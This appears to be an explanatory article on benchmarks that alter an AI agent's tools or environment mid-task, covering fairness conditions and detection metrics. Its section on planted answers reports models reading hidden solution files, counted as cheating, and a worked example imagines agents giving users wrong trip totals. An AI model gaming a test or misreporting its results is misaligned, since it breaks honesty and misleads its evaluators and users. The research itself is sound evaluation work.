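# Benchmarks that change an AI agent's environment partway through a task

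## Testing an agent by changing its environment during a task

An AI agent is a system, today usually a large language model with tools, that works on a task step by step, using the result of each action to choose the next. Most tests keep the agent's environment fixed while it works, but some change it partway through. The evaluator alters a tool, a web page, a rule or some fact of the simulated world, usually without telling the agent, and records whether the agent notices and whether it still reaches its goal. Most such tests for language-model agents date from 2026, but in the 1940s psychologists were already changing the rules of a card-sorting task while people were doing it.

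A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a *harness*, software that supplies its prompt, tools and memory and limits the number of steps. The model acts by writing a *tool call*, a structured request such as a hotel search for given dates. The harness runs the request and returns the result to the model as an *observation*. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on, including its tools. An *episode* is one continuous attempt at a task, from the first observation to the final action.

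Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that testing an agent always means testing the model and the harness together. The guide also distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

### A trip to Lisbon and a change of currency

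Suppose a user asks an agent to book a return flight to Lisbon and the best-rated hotel that keeps the total within $1,000. The agent calls a price-lookup tool, which returns a flight at 500 and three hotels, from highest to lowest rated: the Alfama at 520, the Belém at 455 and the Chiado at 390. The tool doesn't specify a currency, but at this point the prices are in dollars. The trip would cost $1,020 with the Alfama, so the agent chooses the Belém and books the flight.

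Now the evaluator switches the tool's prices to pounds, at $1.30 to the pound. The agent looks up the hotels again before paying and gets 400, 350 and 300, with no error message. This is a *silent fault*, a result that looks normal but is wrong. An *explicit fault* would have shown the agent an error, such as a notice that the service is down.

The agent has some evidence of the change. One hotel may cut its price at any time, but three unrelated hotels have just become 23 percent cheaper within minutes. Suppose the agent can also open each hotel's own page, which still gives the price in dollars. *AdaExploreBench* (2026), a benchmark with unannounced rule changes, names two ways an agent can detect a rule change, which are exploring further and seeing its results get worse. In the Lisbon case, worse results come too late to help because the agent has already spent the money.

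The episode can end in four ways. In the best case, the agent remarks on the uniform drop in prices, opens a hotel page, works out that the tool has switched to pounds, and books the Belém for a true total of $955. An agent can also notice that the prices look wrong but fail to recover. It might guess that they are in euros, convert at $1.10 per euro, and conclude that the Alfama costs $440. Or it might repeat the same lookup until the harness's step limit ends the episode with no hotel booked.

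An agent can also recover without noticing the change. It chose the Belém after the first search, never compares the new numbers with the old ones, and books that hotel as planned. The booking is right, but the agent wrongly tells the user that the trip cost $850. Another agent might neither notice nor recover. The Alfama now seems to fit the budget, at 500 plus 400, so the agent books it, reports a total of $900, and leaves the user with a bill for $1,020.

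*Recovery* here means reaching the original goal after the change, or correctly reporting that the goal is out of reach. If the Belém and the Chiado had both sold out, the agent should have told the user that it couldn't reach the goal.

An ordinary success rate is the share of episodes that reach the goal. It gives the same credit to the agent that worked out the currency and to the agent that never looked, and the same zero to the wrong guess about euros and to the unwitting overspend. Take two agents, each with 100 episodes of the Lisbon task (the figures are invented):

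| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Notices and recovers | 20 | 45 |
| Notices and fails | 5 | 45 |
| Recovers without noticing | 30 | 5 |
| Neither notices nor recovers | 45 | 5 |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share of episodes in which it notices | 25% | 90% |

Agent A misses the change three times out of four, and 30 of its 50 successes come from a plan that happened to survive the change. If the evaluator had made the Belém sell out too, most of those 30 would probably have failed. Its developers might have the harness attach a currency to every price, or check each new price against the last one. Agent B already suspects something in nine episodes out of ten, so more warnings would help it little. It needs to get better at finding out what changed and acting on it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) criticizes agent tests in general for giving a failed attempt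 the same score whether the agent never saw the problem or saw it and couldn't get around it, since the two failures need different fixes.

It is easier to measure whether an agent succeeded than whether it noticed a problem, because an evaluator can check the booking database for success. To tell whether the agent noticed, the evaluator has to rely on what it writes and does during the task, and can easily miscount an agent that notices a problem but doesn't mention it.

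### Card sorting, damaged chips and Monopoly

The clearest ancestor of these tests is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. *On the historical and conceptual background of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* (Eling, Derckx and Maes, 2008) traces it from Narziss Ach's studies of thinking, through work with brain-injured patients around 1920, to its designers Harry Harlow, David Grant and their student Esther Berg. Grant and Berg published *A behavioral analysis of degree of reinforcement and ease of shifting* in 1948.

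*The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the cognitive assessment* (Nyhus and Barceló, 2009) describes the standard version of the test. The person matches up to 128 cards to four key cards. The cards vary in colour, shape and number of figures, and the person has to work out the matching rule by trial and error, using the examiner's feedback. After ten correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning, for example from colour to shape. If the person keeps sorting by colour, psychologists call the mistakes perseverative errors.

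In 1963 the neuropsychologist Brenda Milner found that eighteen patients whose epilepsy arose in one region of the frontal lobes made more of these errors than patients whose epilepsy arose elsewhere. For years researchers expected the same pattern in patients with frontal damage, but it did not hold up well. Nyhus and Barceló collect studies in which damage to the temporal lobes, or even the cerebellum, lowers scores in much the same way, and one from 1991 in which the test classified only 62 percent of patients correctly. The test was much better at showing that a person had failed to switch rules than at showing why. A low score for an AI agent is open to the same doubt. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the design to language models by silently changing, in mid-session, which of several interchangeable groups of tools is reliable.

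Engineers test machines in a similar way through *fault injection*, damaging a system on purpose to see how it responds. In *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (1997), Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer survey methods that range from exposing chips to heavy-ion radiation to overwriting values in memory while a program runs. They treat detecting a fault, isolating it and recovering from it as separate capabilities to test. They also describe experiments on Sun workstations with Ferrari, an injection tool from the University of Texas at Austin, in which many faults in system libraries went undetected because programs seldom ran that code. Likewise, an agent that never looks up another price after the switch to pounds has no chance to notice the change. A fair test therefore has to check the agent's *exposure*, meaning whether its own actions bring it into contact with the change.

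Netflix applied the practice to live services. Its program Chaos Monkey randomly shuts down virtual machines that run the company's services, but only during working hours, so that engineers are on hand. Netflix described it publicly in 2011, according to *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (2025). *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) turned such exercises into a general experimental method. One example uses the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. Engineers make it fail for a small group of users, leave a control group alone, and compare how many people in each group start a video every second. If the rates match, the system has handled the fault. A control group matters just as much when testing agents, since an agent may fail the Lisbon task even when every price is in dollars.

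Kraishan says this engineering tradition measures a system's recovery but not its awareness, because conventional software has no awareness to measure. That is true of the Netflix experiments but less true of older fault injection, which engineers used, among other things, to measure the coverage of error-detection mechanisms. Language-model agents also produce a running commentary in words, which an evaluator can check for signs that the agent has noticed a problem.

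The most direct forerunner within AI is SAIL-ON, a research programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced in February 2019 (DARPA, 2019). AI systems had by then beaten the best human players at chess and Go, which have fixed rules, and the agency wanted systems that could cope when conditions change. Its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novelty as situations that violate "implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". Its examples include a chess game whose objective changes and a poker game in which sevens suddenly become wild.

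The call also criticised researchers for testing their systems on novelties they had designed themselves. SAIL-ON therefore had some teams build novelty generators and others build AI systems to face them, and it required separate metrics for detecting a change and for responding to it. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes one such test, in Monopoly. The agent played 100 games in a row against three programmed opponents. In one of those games the evaluators changed something, such as the rent on a property with a hotel or the order of properties on the board, and the change stayed in force for the remaining games. The agent's developers did not know the possible changes beforehand.

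### Software that changes under a working agent

SAIL-ON has ended, but the problem it studied has become more urgent because language-model agents now act in software that people depend on. People who book a trip themselves usually check the total before paying, but when an unsupervised agent books it, the user doesn't see the total until it appears on their bank statement.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Successful Strategies Fail* that an agent's way of solving a task depends on assumptions that the instructions don't mention, such as that a folder accepts new files, a certain version of a program is present, or a command takes certain arguments. The agent can often check these assumptions only by acting. Changes to software keep breaking them. Basiri and colleagues reported that engineers at Netflix changed live code and settings hundreds of times a day.

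Many agents use outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets providers run servers offering tools to any agent. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) directly measures how a collection of these servers changed over time. Of the tools in the initial versions, 32.5 percent had changed by the latest version and a further 22.1 percent were obsolete. The share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7 percent to 52.0 percent over twelve weeks, mostly because of failed deployments.

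Few of these changes will happen during any one task. If the losses came at an even pace, about 3 percent of the working servers dropped out each week. At that rate, an agent that relies on one server for an hour would lose it mid-task about once in 5,500 attempts. An agent that needs ten servers for a full day would lose at least one about once in 23 attempts, if the servers fail independently. The problem therefore mainly affects long unsupervised jobs. Short benchmark tasks will almost never run into it by chance, so evaluators who want to see how an agent handles a change have to introduce one themselves.

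A server that stops working tends to produce an error, but *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents silent changes in released software. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 of the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, both accept a request to create a repository that gives only its name, but version 1.3 makes the repository public and version 1.4 makes it private. The software that runs an agent can hold a finished request while the server changes, so a request written for version 1.4 may arrive after the operators have gone back to 1.3. Code that the user expected to be private is then open to anyone. Comparing the published descriptions of tools does not always reveal such differences. One release of DBHub, a database tool, let a request alter data in read-only mode, and a later release rejected the same request, although the tool's description had not changed. In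 the GitHub case, stating the privacy setting in the request prevents the problem because both versions follow it.

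## Which changes count as mid-episode changes

A *perturbation* is a change that an evaluator deliberately makes to an agent's environment. It is a *mid-episode change* if it takes effect after the agent has begun acting and before the episode ends. If the agent's steps are numbered from 1 to T, the original environment, E, responds to every step before some step k, and an altered version, E′, responds from step k onwards, with 1 < k ≤ T. The agent therefore gets at least one response from E before E′ replaces it.

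An environment can also change without any perturbation. If the agent books the last room at the Belém, the hotel is full afterwards, but that is how the original environment responds to a booking. Similarly, Pakdamansavoji (2026) points out in *CALVIN-MAX*, a benchmark for simulated robots, that when a robot has to handle a moving object, the motion is part of the task and not an interruption.

### Five ways in which perturbations differ

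Perturbations differ in when they happen, whether the agent sees an error, how long they last, whether anyone tells the agent about them, and whether they affect what the agent is trying to do. The Lisbon trip can illustrate all five differences.

| Property | Possible values | In the Lisbon task |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the episode, during it, or between episodes | The tool quotes pounds from the first search, switches before the agent pays for the hotel, or switches after this trip and before the next |
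| Visibility | Explicit or silent | The lookup returns an error, or it returns plausible numbers |
| Persistence | One call, intermittent, or permanent | One lookup is in pounds, occasional runs of lookups are, or all later ones are |
| Announcement | Announced or unannounced | A notice tells the agent about the new currency, or there is no notice |
| Relevance | Breaks the agent's plan or leaves it intact | The Belém sells out, or the Chiado does |

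The same change can have a different effect depending on when it arrives. Pakdamansavoji gave robots chains of five instructions and ran each case three times: with no change, with a change already in place when an instruction began, and with the same change arriving while the robot was moving. Ten robot-control models, including π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, each went through 1,526 cases. Changes in what the robot saw, such as a shifted camera or different lighting, lowered the success rate by 5.4 percentage points less when they arrived mid-motion than when they were there from the start. For changes to the scene or to the robot itself, such as a moved target, timing made no detectable difference. The advantage of mid-motion changes disappeared when the robot went back to the start of the instruction with the change still in place, so it probably came from progress the robot had already made. Robot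 arms are very different from booking tools, but the result is a reason not to assume that changing an environment at the start has the same effect as changing it halfway.

A change can be visible to the agent without being announced. An explicit error shows the agent that a call has failed, but often not what changed to cause the failure, whereas an announcement describes the change itself. In *AdaExploreBench*, a hidden rule changes partway through a long run of decisions, and the agent receives neither an explicit error nor an announcement.

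*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) classifies failures by persistence, using three terms from dependability engineering. A permanent failure recurs on every call until somebody fixes it, a transient one soon clears up by itself, and an intermittent one comes and goes in bursts. Of 13,824 failures reported in public MCP projects, 91.3 percent were permanent, 8.0 percent intermittent and 0.75 percent transient. Transient failures are probably underrepresented, because few people file a report about a problem that disappears a second later.

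How long a fault lasts determines what the agent should do about it. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses transient faults, which affect only the first call and can be solved with a retry, and permanent faults, which force the agent to find another way to do the task or stop. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), another robot benchmark, records which phase of the task triggers each change and how long the change lasts. It would help if evaluators of tool-using agents published the same information.

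Whether a change is relevant depends on the agent as well as on the change. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) defines novelty by comparing the world with what the agent has already experienced, and counts only differences that matter to the task. One example is CartPole, a simulation in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The program receives the position and speed of the cart and the angle and speed of the pole, but not the strength of gravity. Changing gravity or the length of the pole over a wide range did not affect how well a near-optimal program performed, even though it still used the old values.

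Perturbations can also be irrelevant by accident. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected a fault that cuts off part of a tool's result. The fault was triggered in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the result had only one row.

### What makes a test fair

A failed episode is evidence of poor adaptation only if the goal and the grader stay the same, the old plan stops working, a good outcome is still possible, and the agent can encounter evidence of the change.

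The first three can be written compactly. Let h be the agent's actions before the change, c the rest of its old plan, and G the grader, which gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then a fair test needs

G(h + c, E) = 1,  G(h + c, E→E′) = 0,  and G(h + c′, E→E′) = 1 for some other continuation c′.

Singh and colleagues filter their tasks in much the same way, although they alter the environment before the agent starts. In a mid-episode test, the agent can't take back what it has already done, so the altered task must be solvable from the agent's current position, with its flight already paid for, and not just from the beginning.

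By this standard, the currency switch in the Lisbon task is a weak test, because the old plan of booking the Belém still works. The evaluator could strengthen the test by also grading the total that the agent reports to the user, which would be wrong if the agent followed its old plan. Or the evaluator could make the Belém sell out. The agent would then have to change its plan and book the Chiado, which would bring the trip to $890.

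Pakdamansavoji replayed each case up to the moment of the change to confirm that the task was still feasible, then inspected 400 of one model's cases by eye and judged none infeasible and two unclear. Moving a block can complete or ruin a task by itself, so the benchmark also checks that the verdict stays the same while the robot holds still for 30 steps. A case that fails any of these checks stays in the benchmark, but every success rate uses its result from the run without a change.

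Sometimes no solution remains, and the agent should tell the user so. Zhu and colleagues count a graceful stop as a success when a permanent fault blocks the only route. Kaynar and colleagues give every task an alternative route, so an agent does not succeed by reporting that the data is unavailable. They do, however, grade that answer separately from a made-up one. Mixing possible and impossible tasks keeps evaluators from rewarding an agent that always gives up, which would happen if every task were impossible.

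The condition that tests most often miss is exposure, meaning that the agent actually encounters the change. Iannillo and colleagues switched on fault injection in 450 runs of gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, but in 55 of them the agent never encountered a fault, in some cases because it made no tool calls. Faults lowered the average task-completion score by 60 percent across all the runs, and by 67 percent when those 55 are excluded. Kraishan removed a tool on a known solution path, but agents called it in only 71 percent of runs. Zhu and colleagues avoid much of this problem by attaching the fault to whichever of several equivalent tools the agent calls first.

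An agent can encounter a change without having any evidence of it. If an agent looks up a hotel once, gets a price in pounds with no currency sign, and has no other page to check, it can't know that the currency has changed, so scoring it zero for noticing would be unfair. In the Lisbon task, the agent has evidence from the earlier prices and the hotels' own pages.

### Timeouts, unreliable tools and old habits

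If one call times out halfway through an episode and the tool then works normally, the timing makes this a mid-episode change. It is a poor test of adaptation, though, because the old plan works again once a retry succeeds, so it mostly measures whether the agent keeps retrying. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, each retry after a timeout succeeds half the time, so an agent that retries up to three times gets through with a probability of 87.5 percent.

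A timeout on the agent's first call falls outside the definition, since the agent has never seen the tool work. In Kraishan's experiment, 42.1 percent of the faults occurred at the agent's first or second step. Such early timing hardly affects whether the agent can detect a timeout, which produces an error message, but it makes a silently altered number much harder to detect, since the agent may have no earlier value to compare it with.

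A tool that has always failed 20 percent of the time does not count as a mid-episode change. An agent that calls it ten times has an 89 percent chance of meeting at least one failure, and that failure will look exactly like the single timeout. But the environment is equally unreliable from the first step to the last, so the sensible response is to allow for failures throughout. Experiments of this kind are common. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), for example, applies a fixed fault rate of up to 50 percent to every eligible tool step. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines a fault by its probability, its effect and whether a retry can succeed, but not by when it begins.

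If the failure rate jumped from 20 to 80 percent at step k, that would be a mid-episode change, but the agent would need several calls to detect it. One failure would be too little evidence. Three calls in a row would all fail 0.8 percent of the time at the old rate and 51 percent of the time at the new one. An evaluator who changes a rate has to allow enough calls after the change, and shouldn't conclude that the agent missed it just because it didn't react within the first few.

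An environment altered before the first step does not count as a mid-episode change under the definition above. Suppose an agent tries to save its work in a folder that normally accepts new files, but in this test the folder has been read-only from the start. The agent may well be surprised, but its expectation comes from training. It has no earlier observation from this episode to compare with and no half-finished plan to abandon. It is also hard to know what the agent had reason to expect. The framework of Boult and colleagues requires a record of everything the agent has experienced. For a language model, that would have to include its training data, which may contain many examples of read-only folders.

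### Users who change their minds and software that changes between tasks

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) covers customers who change what they want in the middle of a conversation. Its 315 tasks are set in banking, retail and airlines. A language model plays the customer and works through a list of goals, such as proving their identity, then reviewing transactions, then disputing one of them. The customer switches goals after a helpful step, after four turns on the same goal, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else, and often signals the switch openly.

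AgentChangeBench fails the first condition because it changes the goal and the test for success but leaves the tools and data as they were. The difference matters in practice because a user who cuts the Lisbon budget to $900 has told the agent what it needs to know, whereas if the Belém sells out, the agent has to find that out for itself. Pakdamansavoji also puts revised instructions in a separate category.

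*Recovery* also has a weaker meaning in this benchmark. Rana and colleagues count a switch as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't pass the customer on to a human, even if it never achieves the goal. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2 percent of switches, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6 percent. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 69.9 to 59.5 on overall task success, a weighted score that gives partial credit. Much stronger models have replaced all three, but the reversal shows that acknowledging a new goal doesn't guarantee success on the task.

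*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProEvolve, which changes the software, but not while a task is under way. It starts from a simulated online shop with 51 tools and produces a chain of three new versions. The first adds a capability, such as paying in instalments, the second adds shortcuts between existing data, and the third removes something. Fifty such chains, counting the original shop in each, give 200 versions with 3,000 tasks in total.

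When capabilities disappeared, GPT-5's success rate fell from 0.56 in the original shop to 0.45, and its average number of tool calls rose from 8.1 to 20.6, which Li and colleagues attribute to repeated calls to tools that no longer worked. Qwen3-235B's success rate fell by 0.22, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by 0.03. Li and colleagues say these comparisons isolate single abilities, but they generate new tasks for each version, so the tasks differ as well as the software. Balancing the number of easy and hard tasks only partly corrects for this.

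An agent experiences a change between versions of the shop only if it remembers the earlier version. Li and colleagues also gave agents records of their work in earlier versions. Most then made fewer tool calls but completed no more of their tasks, and some completed fewer, apparently because they relied on outdated knowledge. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception and improved. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with the raw record and worse with a summary of it. *GLOVE* (2026) creates the same difficulty on a simulated shopping site by changing which button is correct between phases. A change between episodes can therefore mislead an agent with memory much as a mid-episode change does, but it doesn't put half-finished work at risk.

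### Answers left in plain sight

An agent can also find something unexpected when nothing has changed during the task. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three existing benchmarks without changing anything else. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents run errands in simulated apps, it was an extra command described in the help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

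They counted how often the agent's own commands revealed the solution, and how often the agent then opened, ran or called it. The agents used gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and further-trained versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
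| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack curiosity about their environment. The experiment would be an unfair test of adaptation, because the old plan still works and nothing forces the agent to revise it. But ignoring the file still hurt performance. Even with the answer in its folder, gpt-oss-120b failed 44 percent of its Terminal-Bench runs.

Agents that saw the solution but never used it don't seem to have been refusing to cheat. Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read what these agents wrote in the three turns after each sighting. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and only 0.2 to 4.9 percent in which one preferred its own approach. In AppWorld, the agent didn't mention the solution in 78 percent of these runs with gpt-oss-120b and 99.6 percent with GLM-4.7. More reasoning also led to more use. After seeing the file in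 Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used it 18 percent of the time on its low reasoning setting and 46 percent on its high one. Asking the agent, at the moment of discovery, whether anything it had observed might be relevant raised use from 37 to 53 percent of all runs.

This evidence is good, but the judge could see only what the agents wrote, and Kraishan cites studies in which models' written reasoning left out cues that had influenced their answers. A model whose training discourages taking leaked answers might decline to use one without mentioning it. In Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution in about half of the runs where it didn't use it, usually without planning to open it, so the agents in those runs had noticed it to some extent. The message asking about relevance could have worked as a reminder of the solution or as permission to use it.

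Other experiments show that models do take planted answers, and that the rules they are given affect how often. *Maco-RL* (2026), which presents a training method for agents, reports that models copied fixes from a project's history and from leftover copies of the code. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid solutions among the files that came with text-based games and counted reading one as cheating. Grok 4.1 Fast cheated in 56.3 percent of its runs, gpt-oss-120b in 11 percent and GPT-5.4 in none, although GPT-5.4 may have scored zero partly because it never found the file. In a separate experiment, five other models all cheated less when the prompt forbade it. Leaving a planted answer alone can therefore look like a lack of curiosity or like honesty, depending on the study.

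In AppWorld, the agents more likely failed to register the answer than held back on principle, since agents that held back would presumably have mentioned it more often. It is harder to tell which explanation fits Terminal-Bench. A cleaner experiment would plant something useful that nobody could mistake for cheating, such as a note that the database has moved to another folder. Mid-episode tests mostly avoid this problem, because an agent that spots a dollar sign on a hotel's own page has no reason to ignore it.

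## Measuring whether an agent noticed

An agent notices a change when it registers that something no longer matches what it had reason to expect. An evaluator can only infer that this has happened.

The result of a task is poor evidence of whether the agent noticed a change. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated fighter jet that has to destroy an ammunition store after the missiles defending it have gained range. In the paper's scoring table, the change counts as detected if the jet hits its target or aborts, and as undetected if the mission fails. By that rule, the Lisbon agent that books the Belém without comparing the new prices with the old ones would count as having noticed.

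### Reports, transcripts, questionnaires and behaviour

The most direct method is to require the agent to report a change. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tested people and AI agents on a version of Angry Birds, a video game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. Partway through a series of levels, something changed, such as the direction of gravity. The human players said after each level whether they had noticed anything new, and some of the agents had to report the level at which they believed the change had occurred. Requiring a report identifies agents that notice a change but would not otherwise mention it. However, it tells the agent that something may change, so the agent may look harder than it would in ordinary use. *NovPhy* also didn't require a description of the change, so a lucky guess counted as noticing it.

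An evaluator who doesn't want to alert the agent can have a judge, usually another language model, read the transcript. Kraishan showed the judge one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, without revealing whether there was a fault. Kraishan also labelled a sample by hand. On the 92 trials that both had labelled, they agreed 85.9 percent of the time about whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

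κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was 0.69, which implies about 55 percent agreement by chance alone. An earlier scheme also separated agents that acknowledged an anomaly from agents that explained it away, but its κ was only 0.47, so Kraishan based no claims on that distinction. In the Lisbon task, an agent acknowledges the anomaly if it writes that the prices look wrong, and explains it away if it writes that the hotels must be having a sale. Under either scheme, an agent that notices a problem but writes nothing about it counts as not having noticed.

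Singh and colleagues give their judge more information than Kraishan's receives, including the instructions, a description of the change, the grader's verdict and the whole transcript. The judge marks the steps at which evidence of the change appeared, the agent treated that evidence as unexpected, and the agent identified the cause well enough to fix the problem. The extra information can help the judge detect subtle reactions that Kraishan's would miss. But the judge may also credit the agent with understanding because the verdict shows that the run succeeded. Singh and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring visible reasoning, commands or outputs to support every label. A stricter check would hide the verdict and include some runs without a change, to measure how often the judge still reports a reaction.

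Some changes leave no evidence in the transcript unless the agent looks for it. In one task from Singh and colleagues, the agent has to build a web application, and the altered settings let the application build normally but make it crash when it starts. One run of GPT-5.5 launched the application, read the error and fixed the settings. Another confirmed that the finished file existed and stopped. The agent in the second run interacted with the changed part of the system but never saw a sign of the change because it didn't check. Singh and colleagues have the judge mark changes like this separately.

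With a questionnaire, researchers don't have to rely on what the agent happens to write. *AdaExploreBench* asks the agent about the hidden rule just before the change and again at the end, and keeps the questions out of the agent's later context. The two sets of answers were identical in 36.3 percent of eligible episodes. Comparing answers doesn't prove whether the agent noticed the change, since they may differ only because it corrected an earlier mistake, or match because it realised that its results no longer made sense but couldn't work out the new rule. Asking only twice also doesn't show when the agent noticed.

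An agent's behaviour can give a rough idea of when it noticed a change. *AdaExploreBench* counts how many cases an agent tests both before and after the change, much as the Lisbon agent might look up the same hotel twice. Agents were more likely to identify the change correctly in episodes where they retested more cases. The rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in order, was 0.66 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.59 for GPT-6 Sol, but only 0.25 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's model retested the most, at 16 cases per episode, but scored 44.5 out of 100 for identifying the change. Gemini 3.8 Flash retested 10 cases per episode and scored 63.7. An agent can retest out of habit, or without comparing the new result with the old one.

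The last kind of evidence comes from inside the agent. Some agents have a *world model*, a component trained to predict what they will observe next. The gap between prediction and observation gives an anomaly score at every step, so evaluators don't have to question the agent or rely on it to report a change. But the score only shows that a prediction failed, which may not affect how the agent chooses its actions.

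### Correctly detected trials and detection delay

Once an evaluator has decided what counts as an alarm, the alarms need scoring. NovPhy uses two measures from SAIL-ON. A trial is a series of tasks that starts in the normal environment, switches to the changed one at a random point and stays there. For trial t, let FP be the number of normal tasks that the agent wrongly flags as changed, and TP the number of changed tasks that it rightly flags. A trial counts as correctly detected if FP = 0 and TP > 0, meaning that there is at least one alarm after the change and none before it. Then

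CDT = (number of correctly detected trials) / (number of trials)

DD = (sum of d over the correctly detected trials) / (number of correctly detected trials)

where d is the number of changed tasks up to and including the one in which the agent raises the alarm. The best possible CDT is 1, and so is the best possible detection delay, DD. The evaluators of the Monopoly agent that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues describe also required an alarm after the change and none before it.

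Here are ten invented trials:

| Trials | Alarm before the change | Alarm after the change | Delay in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | No | Yes | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 9 |
| 7 and 8 | Yes | Yes | Not counted |
| 9 and 10 | No | No | None |

Six of the ten trials are correctly detected, so CDT is 0.6. The delays in those six trials add up to 18, so DD is 3, although one slow trial accounts for 9 of the 18. Trials 7 and 9 both count as zero in CDT, even though the agent raised the alarm too early in trial 7 and missed the change in trial 9. An evaluator who wants to improve the agent should report early alarms and misses separately.

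The delay is also misleading on its own because it leaves out every trial in which the agent missed the change. If the agent had caught only the first two changes, its DD would have improved from 3 to 1 while its CDT fell to 0.2. NovPhy tested Pig Shooter, a simple program that always aims at a pig. It had the shortest delay of the four agents that had to detect changes for themselves, at about 5 tasks, but it correctly detected the change in only about 15 percent of trials. Datalab, a program with six strategies, took about 8 tasks and correctly detected the change in 45 percent. A third program, which fired at random, did so in 28 percent, so even a score well above zero can reflect very little skill. All three programs relied on an added module that reported a change when the share of levels passed shifted. Pig Shooter's results hardly varied, so the module had few shifts to detect.

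The 47 human players did far better, with a CDT of 0.96 and a DD of 1.07, but they had an easier test. They played one to four normal levels before the change, while the agents played one to 40. Every normal level is a chance to raise a false alarm and spoil the trial. If each possible number of normal levels were equally likely, a player who never missed a change but wrongly flagged 5 percent of normal levels would score a CDT of 0.88 on the human version and 0.41 on the agents' version. The gap between people and these agents is probably too wide for trial length alone to explain, but their scores are not directly comparable.

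### False alarms and d′

Many tests of language-model agents use a simpler measure, the *hit rate*, H, which is the share of changed runs in which the agent notices the change. H is uninformative by itself, because an agent that reports a problem after every tool call has a hit rate of 100 percent. The evaluator also needs the *false-alarm rate*, F, the share of unchanged runs in which the agent reports a change or a problem. Kraishan found a false-alarm rate of 26.8 percent in fault-free runs in which the tool call under review had succeeded.

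The sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d-prime") combines the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The index assumes that the agent's evidence follows a bell curve whether or not the environment changes, and that a change shifts the curve without altering its width. The size of that shift is d′. An agent that raises the alarm equally often in changed and unchanged runs has a d′ of 0, whatever its hit rate.

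An invented agent that notices 90 percent of changes but also reports a problem in 80 percent of unchanged runs has a d′ of 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44. A second invented agent that notices 60 percent of changes and raises false alarms in 5 percent of unchanged runs has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.64 = 1.90. The second agent is much better at telling a changed environment from an unchanged one, even though its hit rate is 30 percentage points lower. With the same hit rate and the 26.8 percent false-alarm rate that Kraishan found, its d′ would be only 0.87.

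The two rates are comparable only if the agent has the same number of chances to raise an alarm in both kinds of run. Kraishan's judge therefore reads one tool call in each run, either the faulty call or, if there is none, a call at the midpoint. Also, z is infinite at 0 and 100 percent, so in small experiments evaluators commonly add half a count to the alarms and one to the runs, which turns 20 hits out of 20 into 20.5 out of 21.

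d′ ignores delay because it treats a run as a single yes-or-no judgement, while CDT and DD account for delay but show false alarms less clearly. The related field of detecting new categories in data streams has no standard measure either, and *Prioritizing the Essential* describes a lack of consensus there on how to evaluate detection methods.

### Why a good detector sometimes waits

A detection delay of 1 is the best possible score, but the agent that achieves it is not always the best detector. Suppose a tool fails on 10 percent of calls before a change and 70 percent after it. Before seeing any results, the agent has reason to put the chance that the change has already happened at 2 percent, or odds of 1 to 49. An ideal observer, which knows these figures and reasons perfectly, updates the odds after each call.

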